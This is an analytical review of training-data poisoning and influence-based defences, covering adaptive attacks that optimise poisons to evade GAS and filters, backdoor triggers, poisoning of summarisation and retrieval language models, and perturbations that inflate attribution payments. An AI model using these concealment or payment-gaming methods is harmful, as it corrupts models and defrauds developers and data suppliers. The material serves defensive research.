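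This is good evidence for tracing by groups. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the approach to models that many participants train together. The same evidence is weaker for methods that rank examples one at a time. GAS, for example, compares gradient directions and gives each poison its own score, which an attacker can try to minimise directly.

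### Too few poisons to notice

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three situations in which GAS and their scan for likely targets could fail. The attacker might need very few poisons, control so much of the data (they give 10% as an example) that the poisons are no longer outliers, or craft poisons that look no more influential than clean examples.

The first weakness is that the scan may miss attacks that use few poisons. It standardises the influence scores for each test input, then ranks the inputs by their $\kappa$-th highest score, where the defender chooses $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 10$ prevents one or two odd training images from raising an alarm, but the scan may then also miss an attack with nine poisons.

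In the attack on film reviews, $\kappa$ was 10, and sets of fewer than 10 poisons did not reliably change the classifier's answer anyway. But a backdoor in a speech recogniser worked with as few as six poisons. For that test, Hammoudeh and Lowd lowered $\kappa$ to the number of poisons whenever there were fewer than 10. A real defender would not know that number, so the good results with small attacks are somewhat optimistic.

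### Choosing images that already score low

A backdoor often uses a fixed trigger, such as one bright pixel. This leaves the attacker little to optimise, but they can still choose which images to add the trigger to. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on a classifier of automobiles and dogs, using a backdoor that makes the classifier label automobiles as dogs.

Their attacker trains a surrogate model with the same architecture, settings, clean data and random starting parameters as the victim's model. A real attacker would not know the starting parameters. The attacker then computes GAS scores for 2,000 candidate images with the trigger and adds the 150 lowest-scoring ones to the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried both a surrogate trained on clean data and one that already contained the backdoor. The table gives the average AUPRC over three triggers.

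| How the attacker chose the 150 images | GAS | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.997 | 0.613 |
| Lowest scores on a backdoored surrogate | 0.940 | 0.772 |
| Lowest scores on a clean surrogate | 0.925 | 0.356 |

GAS performs only slightly worse, probably because every candidate has the same trigger and the same false label. The model learns the backdoor from those two features, which also push the gradients of all the candidates in a similar direction, whatever else the images contain. Picking the lowest-scoring 7.5% of candidates exploits only the remaining variation.

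TracInCP improved against one version of the attack and got much worse against the other. The attacker had selected poisons for their gradient direction, but TracInCP also depends on gradient length, so a poison chosen to evade one method can become easier to detect with another. Images that align poorly with the backdoor may be harder for the model to fit, which would lengthen their gradients and raise their TracInCP scores, but Hammoudeh and Lowd do not test this explanation.

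The experiment assumed the attacker knew too much, but it also tested a case that was easy for the defender. When the attacker did not adapt, GAS had scored at least 0.977 on automobiles and dogs with each trigger, but only 0.738 to 0.951 on a backdoor that makes airplanes look like birds. Seed selection might lower the scores more on that backdoor. Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report how often the backdoor worked with the selected images.

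### Optimising poisons against GAS

An attacker who can adjust every pixel has much more freedom. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted a 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues that targets one unaltered image and leaves the poisons' labels correct. To get a particular photograph of a bird classified as a dog, the attacker makes small changes to photographs of dogs.

The attack exploits the last layer of the network. Earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space. The attacker alters the dog photographs until their features surround those of the bird. Any flat boundary that keeps all of those photographs on the "dog" side must put the bird there too.

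The adapted attack adds a penalty for high GAS scores. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\widehat{\text{GAS}} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\left\lVert \phi_j(x_t) - \sum_{l=1}^{K} c_{l,j}\,\phi_j(x_l) \right\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_j(x_t) \rVert^2},
\qquad
\widehat{\text{GAS}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \cos(g_{l,j},\, g_{t,j}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the target, $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the poisons, and $\phi_j$ gives an image's features in surrogate model $j$. The weights $c_{l,j}$ are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each surrogate, so the large fraction is zero when some weighted average of the poisons' features exactly matches the target's. The gradients for poison $l$ and the target are $g_{l,j}$ and $g_{t,j}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to concealment.

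The penalty was large enough to matter in the experiment, where $K$ was 40, $m$ was 4 and $\lambda$ was 0.01. If the attacker can lower the cosines by 0.1 on average, the sum of 160 cosines falls by 16, which lowers the objective by 0.16. Starting from a perfect match, the attacker would accept this change even if it made the poisons' average miss the target's features by 28% of their length in every surrogate.

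The hat on GAS marks it as an estimate. The true score uses checkpoints from the victim's training run, which depends on the poisons. Changing one pixel changes the next parameter update, and therefore every later checkpoint and the gradients computed there. An exact calculation would have to follow the pixel's effect through the entire run, which Hammoudeh and Lowd consider intractable. The attacker also doesn't know the random seed, so they can't reproduce the run.

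The attacker therefore trains one model on the clean data, saves four evenly spaced checkpoints and keeps them fixed. The attacker then has to calculate only the pixel's direct effect on the poison's own gradient at each checkpoint. This estimate ignores how the poisons change the model during training. It is also coarse because it uses only four checkpoints, while the defender may have saved many more.

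Even this version needed a lot of memory. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, dividing by a gradient's length links every parameter to every other, so the memory needed grows with the square of the number of parameters. In practice, the attack used at least 12 times as much memory as before. On graphics cards with 11.5 gigabytes, that limited it to 40 poisons instead of 50, and to four surrogate checkpoints.

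A better-equipped attacker would not face the same limits, and a careful one could use far fewer computing resources. The slope of a cosine with respect to a gradient is a single list of numbers, and a second backward pass through the network can turn it into pixel changes without storing a value for every pair of parameters. Witches' Brew already crafts poisons by aligning their gradients with the target's, and Shan and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

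The original attack succeeded in 77.9% of attempts. In the smaller set-up, it succeeded in 64.3% before the attacker tried to hide anything, a drop Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute to using fewer surrogates. The success rate was 63.1% with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 50.0% at 0.02, and 4.8% at 0.1. They chose 0.01 because it was the largest value that did not significantly reduce success.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the result as reducing the attacker's success rate by 19%, but nearly all of that reduction came from the hardware. Concealment at this setting accounted for 1.2 percentage points. The steep fall at higher settings raises the question of whether better concealment must eventually make the attack less effective. Before that point, an attacker might well accept a success rate of 50% in return for better concealment, but Hammoudeh and Lowd give no detection results for $\lambda = 0.02$.

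### How well the optimised poisons hid

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the average AUPRC of the GAS ranking fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The effect varied among the four pairs of classes tested. For birds that the attacker wanted classified as dogs, AUPRC fell from 0.77 to 0.65, but for frogs that the attacker wanted classified as deer, it rose from 0.83 to 0.86. The results also varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of roughly 0.13 to 0.25.

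Using a smaller set-up did more to hide the poisons than adding the concealment term did. GAS averaged about 0.90 against the original attack, which used 50 poisons and more surrogates. In the smaller set-up, it fell to 0.73 even when the attacker gave concealment no weight. One possible reason is that an attacker with fewer surrogates makes more poisons that barely work, and those should get low scores.

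Checkpoints that the attacker did not anticipate may help the defender. When Hammoudeh and Lowd computed GAS from the starting parameters alone, its average AUPRC rose from 0.65 to 0.73 under the adapted attack, better than the full method. The attacker had optimised against four later stages of training, and a poison hidden at those stages may still be detectable at the start. The results of this version varied even more between trials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

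The scan for likely targets still worked well. Each test mixed one target with 450 other images, and the AUPRC for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78. With a single target, these values correspond to typical ranks of 1.16 and 1.28. The defender had set $\kappa$ to 2 for this attack, so two highly influential poisons were enough to expose the target, and an attacker would have had to hide nearly all 40 of them.

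That success depended on the choice of method. The GAS variant that normalises each layer separately had ranked poisons better in the image backdoor, but it averaged only 0.51 in the scan for targets before adaptation and 0.37 after.

Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that their defence still identifies the poisons and the target and repairs the damage, but the clean-up results are less reassuring. The table compares how their loop of deletion and retraining handled the original and adapted attacks.

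| Target and false label | Success before clean-up, original | Success before clean-up, adapted | Poisons deleted, original | Poisons deleted, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird as dog | 91.4% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 36.0% |
| Dog as bird | 80.0% | 57.1% | 54.1% | 21.6% |
| Frog as deer | 60.0% | 38.1% | 36.0% | 17.5% |
| Deer as frog | 80.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% |

In three of the four cases, the share of poisons that the loop deleted fell by about half, leaving about 26, 31 and 33 of the 40 poisons in the training set. The target's error disappeared every time, but only because the loop guarantees that it will.

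The comparison cannot establish that concealment halved the clean-up, because the original attack used more poisons and more surrogates, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report no clean-up results for the smaller set-up without concealment. Deletion fell in the same three cases in which the attack became less successful. A weaker attack may need fewer deletions before the model classifies the target correctly and the loop stops. The figures are also unstable. In a separate experiment with 50 poisons and no adaptation, the loop deleted only 38.0% of the poisons in the bird-as-dog case, almost the same as the 36.0% under the adapted attack.

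How much the remaining poisons matter depends on what the defender wants. If a few poisons caused most of the attack's effect, as Li and colleagues later found with Witches' Brew, the rest may be nearly harmless. But they may become dangerous again if the attacker adds a few more, or if retraining with a different random seed makes them more effective.

A short, accurate list may be enough for an investigator who wants to know where the poisons came from. In the dog-as-bird case, the loop deleted about nine poisons and, on average, at most about one clean image. In the deer-as-frog case, it deleted 34 poisons but also roughly 40 clean images, so the longer list was less accurate.

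The adapted attack thus failed to hide its target or stop the repair of that one prediction, but much of the poison stayed in the data. The attack was also weak. Hammoudeh and Lowd reasonably chose it because GAS had done worst against the original version. They did not adapt the text attack, against which GAS had been almost perfect, because they reasoned that swapping whole words gives an attacker less freedom than adjusting pixels.

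### Slipping below a fixed cut-off

Some defenders use influence scores only to shortlist examples, so an attacker only has to keep poisons off the shortlist, not push them to the bottom of the ranking. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, study this kind of defence for language models that summarise documents. Their attacks, which need no trigger, alter the summaries in a fine-tuning dataset so that the model learns to reverse the sentiment of its sources, insert toxic language, change facts or portray social groups unfairly.

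The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect dataset and estimates each example's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents. The defender then checks the top 20% by size of influence for summaries that contradict the sentiment or facts of their source, contain toxic language or show bias. Finally, the defender adjusts the model to increase its loss on the flagged examples, which partly reverses what it learned from them.

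Under ordinary attacks, 87–89% of the poisons were in the top 20%. Shortening the list to the top 10% reduced the share to 71–73%, and lengthening it to the top 50% tripled the false positives. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 500 poisons, the 20% cut-off would send 2,000 examples to the second stage and miss about 60 poisons. It would miss more if an attacker could keep the poisons' influence moderate.

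Thota and Nilizadeh tested four adaptive strategies: giving poisons moderate influence, mixing changes of sentiment with toxic language, masking the gradients that reveal poisons, and spreading poisons across training batches. They measured recovery, the share of poisoned examples whose effect no longer appeared in the model's behaviour after the clean-up. Recovery fell from 85.3% under ordinary attacks to between 78% and 82% under the adaptive ones. It depends on both detection and the later adjustment of the model, so the fall does not measure how many more poisons were left off the shortlist.

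For defenders who have no clean validation data, Thota and Nilizadeh propose building a validation set from low-influence examples, on the assumption that these are clean. This would make low-scoring poisons more dangerous, because an attacker who knows about the method could design poisons that score low enough to enter the set. The defender would then use poisoned examples to measure influence and to set the thresholds for the second stage.

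Their other defence tests only the finished model, without using influence scores. The defender makes small changes that preserve the meaning of documents' opening sentences, such as misspellings or synonyms, and measures how much more often the model's summaries leave out their content. If a model omits the opening sentences 20% of the time normally and 30% after the changes, its sensitivity is (30 − 20)/20 = 0.5. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones. The defender flags any model whose sensitivity is at least two standard deviations above the average for known clean models.

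This test caught every poisoned model under ordinary attacks, with no false alarms, and 95–98% of them under the adaptive ones. Lowering a poison's influence score does not directly help it evade the test. However, none of the four strategies aimed to make a poisoned model less sensitive to changes in the opening sentences, so the test has not been tried against poisons designed to evade it. It also cannot identify the poisoned examples, so a defender who wants to remove them still needs a way to find them.

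## Whether an effective poison must be detectable

Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence relies on the idea that a small set of poisons must be highly influential to be effective, and so must stand out. If that is right, an attacker cannot make a small set of poisons both effective and hard to detect.

### The argument from necessary influence

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose the attacker must raise the model's output for the wrong label by an amount $D$, and the effects of $k$ poisons simply add up. On average, each poison then contributes $D/k$. Suppose also that clean influence scores centre on zero with spread $s$, and that an alarm sounds for any score above $z$ times $s$. Every poison can stay below the alarm only if

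$$\frac{D}{k} < z s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k > \frac{D}{z s}.$$

For example, with invented numbers, let $D = 10$, $s = 0.05$ and $z = 4$. The alarm sounds above 0.2, so the attacker needs more than 50 poisons to keep every contribution below that threshold. With 40, the average contribution is 0.25, so at least one poison must trigger the alarm.

However, the model guarantees detection of only one poison. One of the 40 could contribute about 2.4 and the other 39 just under 0.2 each. A defender who deletes the detected one would then leave about three-quarters of the effect in place.

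A group of poisons can avoid triggering the alarm and still be noticeable. Sixty poisons would contribute 0.167 each, or 3.3 times the spread. If 10,000 clean scores follow a normal distribution, which Hammoudeh and Lowd found to be roughly true of GAS, only about four would be that high. A defender who counts high scores would notice 60 more. With 200 poisons, each contributes 0.05, and about 1,600 clean examples score at least as high. The defender might still suspect an attack but could not tell which examples to delete.

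The measure of spread matters too. If the defender used the standard deviation, planting one example with a score of 20 in a set of 10,000 would raise it from 0.05 to about 0.21. Until the defender deleted that example and recalculated, an attack could go undetected with 13 poisons instead of 51. Hammoudeh and Lowd's robust measure avoids this because an attacker would have to control about half of the scores to change it at will. It is roughly the lower quartile of the differences between pairs of scores, multiplied by 2.22 to match the standard deviation for normal data.

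A larger dataset does not necessarily help the attacker. Each example usually has less influence as the dataset grows, so the spread of clean scores shrinks. If the spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, the attacker must control the same share of the data, so an attack that needs 50 examples in 10,000 needs 5,000 in a million. But a larger dataset also produces more false alarms. With $z = 4$ and normal scores, the alarm flags about 320 clean examples in ten million. Raising $z$ to 5 reduces that to about three but lets each poisoned example contribute a quarter more without being flagged.

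### Easy targets, wrong scores and unknown targets

The required shift $D$ depends on the target. If the model is already unsure about an input, a shift of 1 might be enough, and then six poisons could avoid triggering the alarm. An attacker who needs one particular email to reach an inbox must achieve whatever $D$ that email requires, while one who would be satisfied with any of a thousand emails can pick the one that requires the smallest $D$.

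The argument also concerns a poison's true effect, but the alarm depends on its measured score. In the line example, the high-leverage poison's influence-function score was only a tenth of its true effect. If a method underestimated every poison by that much and scored clean data correctly, the attacker in the illustration would need more than five poisons to avoid the alarm, instead of more than 50. The formula does not apply directly to GAS, because GAS scores need not add up to $D$.

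Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that an attacker may be able to disguise the poisons' gradients at the end of training, but that those gradients must align with the target's at some point during training, or the poisons could not have changed the prediction. A method that uses many checkpoints can therefore catch poisons that a method using only the final parameters would miss.

This version has a gap. In the idealised form of TracIn, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the target's loss, but the poisons' share is not fixed. Poisons can change how the model responds to clean examples, and later training steps on those examples may then cause much of the fall. TracIn would attribute that part of the fall to the clean data, even though it would not have happened without the poisons.

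Finally, the defender must compute influence on an input that the poison affects. Suppose a poison contributes 0.25 to its target and nothing to any other input. If the defender averages its influence over 1,000 inputs that include the target, its score is 0.00025. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid averaging by examining each suspect input separately, but they scan only inputs that the defender already considers worth checking. To detect a backdoor, at least one of those inputs must contain the trigger.

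To reduce the computation needed for very large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a quick first pass that may use only the final checkpoint, followed by a full analysis of, for example, the most suspicious 10% of inputs. An attacker who knew this would need to disguise the poisons only at the final checkpoint. Their argument about alignment during training was meant to cover this case.

### Poisons whose effects do not add up

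*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to restate the argument without assuming that effects add. The paper treats a backdoor trigger as a feature, meaning any property that an input either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on inputs with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The paper defines the feature's strength at $k$ as the gain from one more such example, $s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$.

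For a backdoor with $p$ poisons, these gains must add up to the whole shift:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s(k) = g(p) - g(0) = D.$$

The average gain is therefore exactly $D/p$, no matter how strongly the poisons interact. An effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisons, but not necessarily at the number where the defender measures it.

In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, measuring a backdoor's strength did little to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They put the backdoor in 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and trained models on random halves of the data. Each half contained about 1,250 poisons, already more than the backdoor needed, so adding another had almost no effect. Using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, they found that a random poison had a 60.9% chance of ranking above a random clean image on this measure, where guessing would give 50%. In seven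 other experiments, the chance was at least 97%.

Training each model on 30% of the data instead left about 750 poisons in its training set and raised the figure to 99.3%. An attacker can weaken the measured effect by adding more poisons than necessary, and a defender can recover it by training on smaller samples. But the defender does not know how many poisons there are, so may have to try several sample sizes. Each of these experiments involved training 100,000 models.

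### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show that an influential group of examples is malicious. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A model trained on these images became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a backdoor, but an unpoisoned dataset could plausibly include cats in hats too.

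Models can learn some triggers from clean data, without an attacker, in the same way that they would learn a backdoor. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers on another animal make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisons lie apart from clean data. Some assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Others assume that training on poisons does not help the model classify clean images, but poisons with correct labels can help.

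Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, compared with other features that appear in the same number of examples. The detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. For each training image $x$, fit a datamodel, a list of weights $w_{x,i}$ with one weight for each training example $i$. The sum of the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the output on $x$ of a model trained on that subset.
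2. Estimate the strength of a group $G$ of training examples by how much more its members support one another than outsiders support them:

$$\text{strength}(G) \approx \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\left( \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} w_{x,i} - \frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{x,i} \right).$$

3. Search for the strongest groups of several sizes. Start from a random group and keep swapping members for outsiders while this increases the strength. Repeat from 1,000 random starts for each size.
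4. Score each example by how often it appears in the groups found, giving more weight to small groups. Delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

The detector does not need to know the target, because the poisoned training images serve as the test inputs. This suits backdoors, whose trigger appears in the training set. Poisons that target a single unaltered test image may not support one another this way.

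Across eight backdoor experiments, the attacks reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to between 11% and 76%. Cleaning the training set restored it to 83–85% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In most cases, the method deleted far more examples than were poisoned, typically 10% of the training set when 1.5% or 5% of it was poisoned.

An attacker could try to evade this detector by making the backdoor weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the planted one. This is a good answer if the defender wants a model that is hard to manipulate, but it helps less if the defender wants to know who planted the data, because the search could return innocent photographs of tennis balls and leave the attacker's images in place.

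### What concealment costs the attacker

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ask which properties of a poison set an attacker cannot remove without weakening the attack. They study datasets of paired images and text, and their answer concerns patterns that poisons share, such as a trigger or a repeated false association, instead of individual examples. Suppose the poisons make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and use $m$ patterns. The total shift $D$ is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the patterns' contributions $I_1, \dots, I_m$, plus a remainder $R$ for interactions and approximation errors. A pattern's contribution depends on how common it is among the poisons and how much the examples carrying it move the model on average. Since the largest contribution cannot be below the average,

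$$\max_j I_j \ge \frac{D - |R|}{\varepsilon m}.$$

This is the defenders' argument applied to patterns instead of examples. Splitting the poisons among 50 accounts or 5,000 slightly different images does not lower the bound if they share a pattern, but using eight patterns instead of one divides the bound by eight. The bound also assumes that $|R|$ is smaller than $D$, which excludes attacks that could succeed through interactions alone.

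TraceGuard filters the data before anyone trains a model, so it cannot measure the contributions themselves. It uses pretrained image and text encoders to look for likely side effects. For example, it checks whether an unusual phrase recurs in many captions, or whether examples with similar images have unexpectedly different text. It ranks the data in five ways and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. Li, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not guarantee that these signs will separate poisons from clean data.

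The results suggest that effective poisons are often detectable. Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. In another test, Li, Xiao and colleagues made weaker and stronger versions of five attacks, keeping the share of poisons the same. The stronger versions stood out more, which is direct evidence of a trade-off between effectiveness and concealment.

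They then gave an attacker full knowledge of the filter. The attacker could make small changes to the images so that similar images had similar text, vary the wording of the poisoned text, or do both. The table shows selected results for three attacks, averaged over three training runs. BadCLIP++ attacks a model that matches images with text, MP-Nav attacks one that answers questions about images, and Text-Guided Backdoor attacks one that retrieves images.

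| Attack | Change made to evade the filter | Success without the filter | Share of poisons removed | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
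| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

The BadCLIP++ attacker could hide nearly all the poisons, but only by ruining the attack. Changing the images did similar damage to the MP-Nav attack without hiding most of the poisons. These failures do not prove that an effective poison must be detectable. The attacker in this test ran only 40 optimisation steps from two starting points, and a better optimisation might find images that avoid detection while keeping the attack effective.

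Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample for this filter. Two wordings were enough to hide most of its poisons, with no clear loss of effectiveness. The success rate rose from 26.5% to 33.9%, but the increase means little because the second figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across training runs. The fall in detection from 100% to 12.7% is much clearer. The poisons presumably still had a strong joint influence on the model, as the bound requires, but the indirect signs the filter relies on no longer revealed it.

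Other tests also show that an influence can exist without being visible to a detector. TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ poison with one pretrained encoder and 1% of them with another, though the poisons were the same. It also removed 5–10% of the examples from datasets with no poisons, and 20% from a mixture of several clean sources. Ordinary data contains shared patterns that look suspicious.

An attacker also does not have to hide most of the poisons. TraceGuard detected 91% of those in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. When Li, Xiao and colleagues deleted only the detected poisons and kept all the clean data, the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% before. Deleting every poison reduced this to 1.6%. These figures come from a single training run, but the success rate fell far less than it would have if each poison contributed an equal share. The missed 9% were enough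 to sustain the attack, as with the redundant backdoors that survived partial deletion.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which partial removal was more useful. SAGE starts from a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Using a network trained on a separate dataset, it compares every other training image with these examples and deletes those that look more like the poisoned ones than the clean ones. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it deleted 126 of 250 poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. The attack went from six successes to two in 20 attempts, which is only weak evidence that it needed most of its poisons.

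On CIFAR-10, SAGE did much better with two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images. Against three attacks on single unaltered images, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons and held the attacks' success rate to 5% or less, while deleting at most 2% of the data. It was less effective against four backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

SAGE depends on the poisons resembling one another. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make them more diverse, though each poison would then have a weaker effect. In the additive model, the attacker would make up for this by adding more poisons. Knowing two of them would then reveal less about the rest, however carefully the expert had verified those two. Han and colleagues have not tested this attack, so SAGE's results show only how well it finds poisons that were not deliberately made diverse.

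Even if more effective poisons are easier to detect on average, that may give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that repeated attempts can produce harmful training data that passes a safety screen.

### Influence that is present but too costly to find

Even if every effective attack leaves a trace, the defender needs a practical way to find it. In the illustration with 10,000 examples, the defender could measure the joint effect of any 50 by deleting them and retraining the model. But there are about $3 \times 10^{135}$ possible sets of 50, which is too many to test them all.

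Khaddaj and colleagues' detector faces a version of this problem. Once the datamodels are ready, finding the strongest group of a given size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of one search, so they instead started from random groups and swapped examples. That worked well against the backdoors they tried. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a backdoor that was not designed to make the search difficult may be an easy one.

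An adaptive attacker would look for poisons that are hard to detect. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an attacker plants false passages among the documents that a language model consults before answering. They ask whether an attack's influence could be present in the data but computationally infeasible to detect, and leave the question open. Such an attack on training data would be consistent with the argument from necessary influence and still escape any defender with realistic computing resources.

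## Perturbing data so that it scores higher

A supplier who wants more money only needs their data to score high, regardless of what else it teaches the model, whereas a poisoner's data has to change the model and still score low.

*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., 2026) reports that researchers, attribution companies and royalty-collecting organisations have called for AI developers to pay authors according to attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) tested how much a supplier could inflate such payments by altering the data.

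### Paying for the highest scores

In Wang and colleagues' setting, a developer trains a model, takes in more data from suppliers and trains again. The developer then computes every training example's influence on each of a set of validation examples. For each validation example, the $k$ training examples with the highest scores split the payment equally. If $D$ is the training set, $V$ the validation set and $A$ the attacker's examples, the attacker's share of the money is

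$$C(A) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{|\text{TopK}(D, v) \cap A|}{k}.$$

With $k = 100$, for instance, a supplier with three examples in the top 100 for one validation image and none for another receives 1.5% of the payment for the two images. Since the shares always add up to 1, a supplier who inflates their own share reduces the combined share of the others.

Suppliers earn only from examples above the cut-off and lose nothing on examples far below it. An example that strongly helps on half of the validation set and does equal harm on the other half can therefore earn its supplier more than one that helps a little on all of it.

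The attacker can change only their own examples. Repeated rounds help them because the previous model is already in use when they prepare their next contribution, and most of that model's training data will be reused in the next round.

### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack suits a supplier who has data similar to the developer's. It borrows its first step from membership inference, where an attacker trains surrogate models to work out whether a particular example was in someone's training set. It works as follows:

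1. Train several surrogate models on the similar data, and set some of that data aside as a stand-in for the developer's validation set.
2. For an example the attacker plans to supply, compute the dot product of its gradient and each stand-in validation example's gradient on every surrogate.
3. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises these dot products fastest.
4. Repeat, keeping the total change small.

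For an input $x$ with label $y$, surrogates $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ and stand-in validation set $V'$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that maximises an objective of the form

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v \in V'} \nabla L(x+\delta, y; \theta_m) \cdot \nabla L(v; \theta_m).$$

TracInCP adds up the same kind of dot product, and influence functions insert an inverse Hessian between the two gradients. A change that raises the dot products may therefore raise scores under several methods, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the developer uses. Using several surrogate models makes the change less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

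The attacker maximizes a sum of dot products as a proxy for payment. Payment jumps when an example enters the top $k$ and stays the same otherwise, so gradient ascent can't optimize it directly. Raising the sum usually increases payment, but an attacker could raise it without moving any example past the cut-off.

### Why the attacker can ignore retraining

The attacker optimises against models that never saw the altered example, but the developer computes its score after training on it. Accounting for this difference would mean following a pixel's effect through a whole training run, which Hammoudeh and Lowd found impractical when they tried to hide poisons from GAS. Wang and colleagues justify skipping this calculation for influence functions. They prove that retraining after altering one of $n$ training examples changes that example's score, and the other examples' scores, by an amount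 of order $1/n$.

The reason is that each example has a weight of only $1/n$ in the average loss. Replacing one example changes the average gradient and the Hessian by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the trained parameters move by a similar amount. The altered example's own gradient, however, changes in full. (The scores here leave out the constant factor $1/n$ in the influence function, which has no effect on the ranking.)

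For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is the number it predicts, and its loss on an example $x$ is half the squared error. Training then sets $\theta$ to the average of the training data, the Hessian is 1, and the influence of $x$ on a validation example $v$ is $(\theta - v)(\theta - x)$. If the 11,000 training examples average 0, the validation example is 3, and the attacker's example is 1, then the attacker's example scores 3.

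If the attacker moves it to 2 and $\theta$ stays at 0, the score rises to 6. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 1/11,000 and lowers the score only slightly, to 5.9995. The score of an honest example at 1 falls from 3 to 2.9996. The attacker could have predicted almost all of the gain from the old model.

The argument requires a smooth loss with a single, well-defined minimum and bounded gradients and second derivatives. It also leaves the constant that multiplies $1/n$ unspecified. An attacker who creates outliers moves towards cases where this constant is large, like the high-leverage poison in the line-fitting example. Altering 100 examples at once can also multiply the effect by 100, although 100/11,000 is still less than 1%.

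Deep networks do not generally meet these conditions, and Karthikeyan K and Søgaard found that retraining can reorder their influence-function rankings even when the data is unchanged. The theorem gives a reason to try the attack on deep networks, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack needs no similar data or surrogates. The attacker queries the developer's current model and changes each input to raise the model's loss on the correct label. A simple method is to alter a few pixels, query the model again, and keep the alteration if the probability of the correct label has fallen. The results are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites evidence that such inputs are very atypical of the data networks normally learn from.

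Atypical examples tend to score high partly because the model fits them badly, which gives them large gradients. A seller who makes an example atypical therefore avoids the low-loss penalty. Some of this advantage disappears when the developer trains on the altered example and the model learns to fit it. Influence functions give atypical examples a second advantage, because the inverse Hessian magnifies gradients in directions where the rest of the data provides little curvature.

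The payment rule also rewards outliers. In the one-parameter model, an example at 3 matches the validation example exactly and scores 9. An outlier at 100 scores about 299 after retraining. If the validation example is at −3 instead, the outlier scores about −301, but the supplier loses nothing when a score is negative. The attacker can therefore profit without knowing what the validation set contains.

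This effect can be large. Suppose that an attacker controls 100 of 11,000 examples, that $k$ is 100, and that all scores follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. The attacker's expected share of the top $k$ is 0.9%. Doubling the length of the attacker's gradients, without improving their direction, doubles all their scores, positive and negative, and raises that share to about 11.5%.

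Removing the example at 100 would raise the loss on the validation example at 3 by about 0.027, which is what the score of 299 predicts after division by $n$. The score is therefore not an estimation error, and a more accurate attribution method would give the same answer. The developer intended to pay for useful data, but under this rule pays for data that has a large effect on individual predictions.

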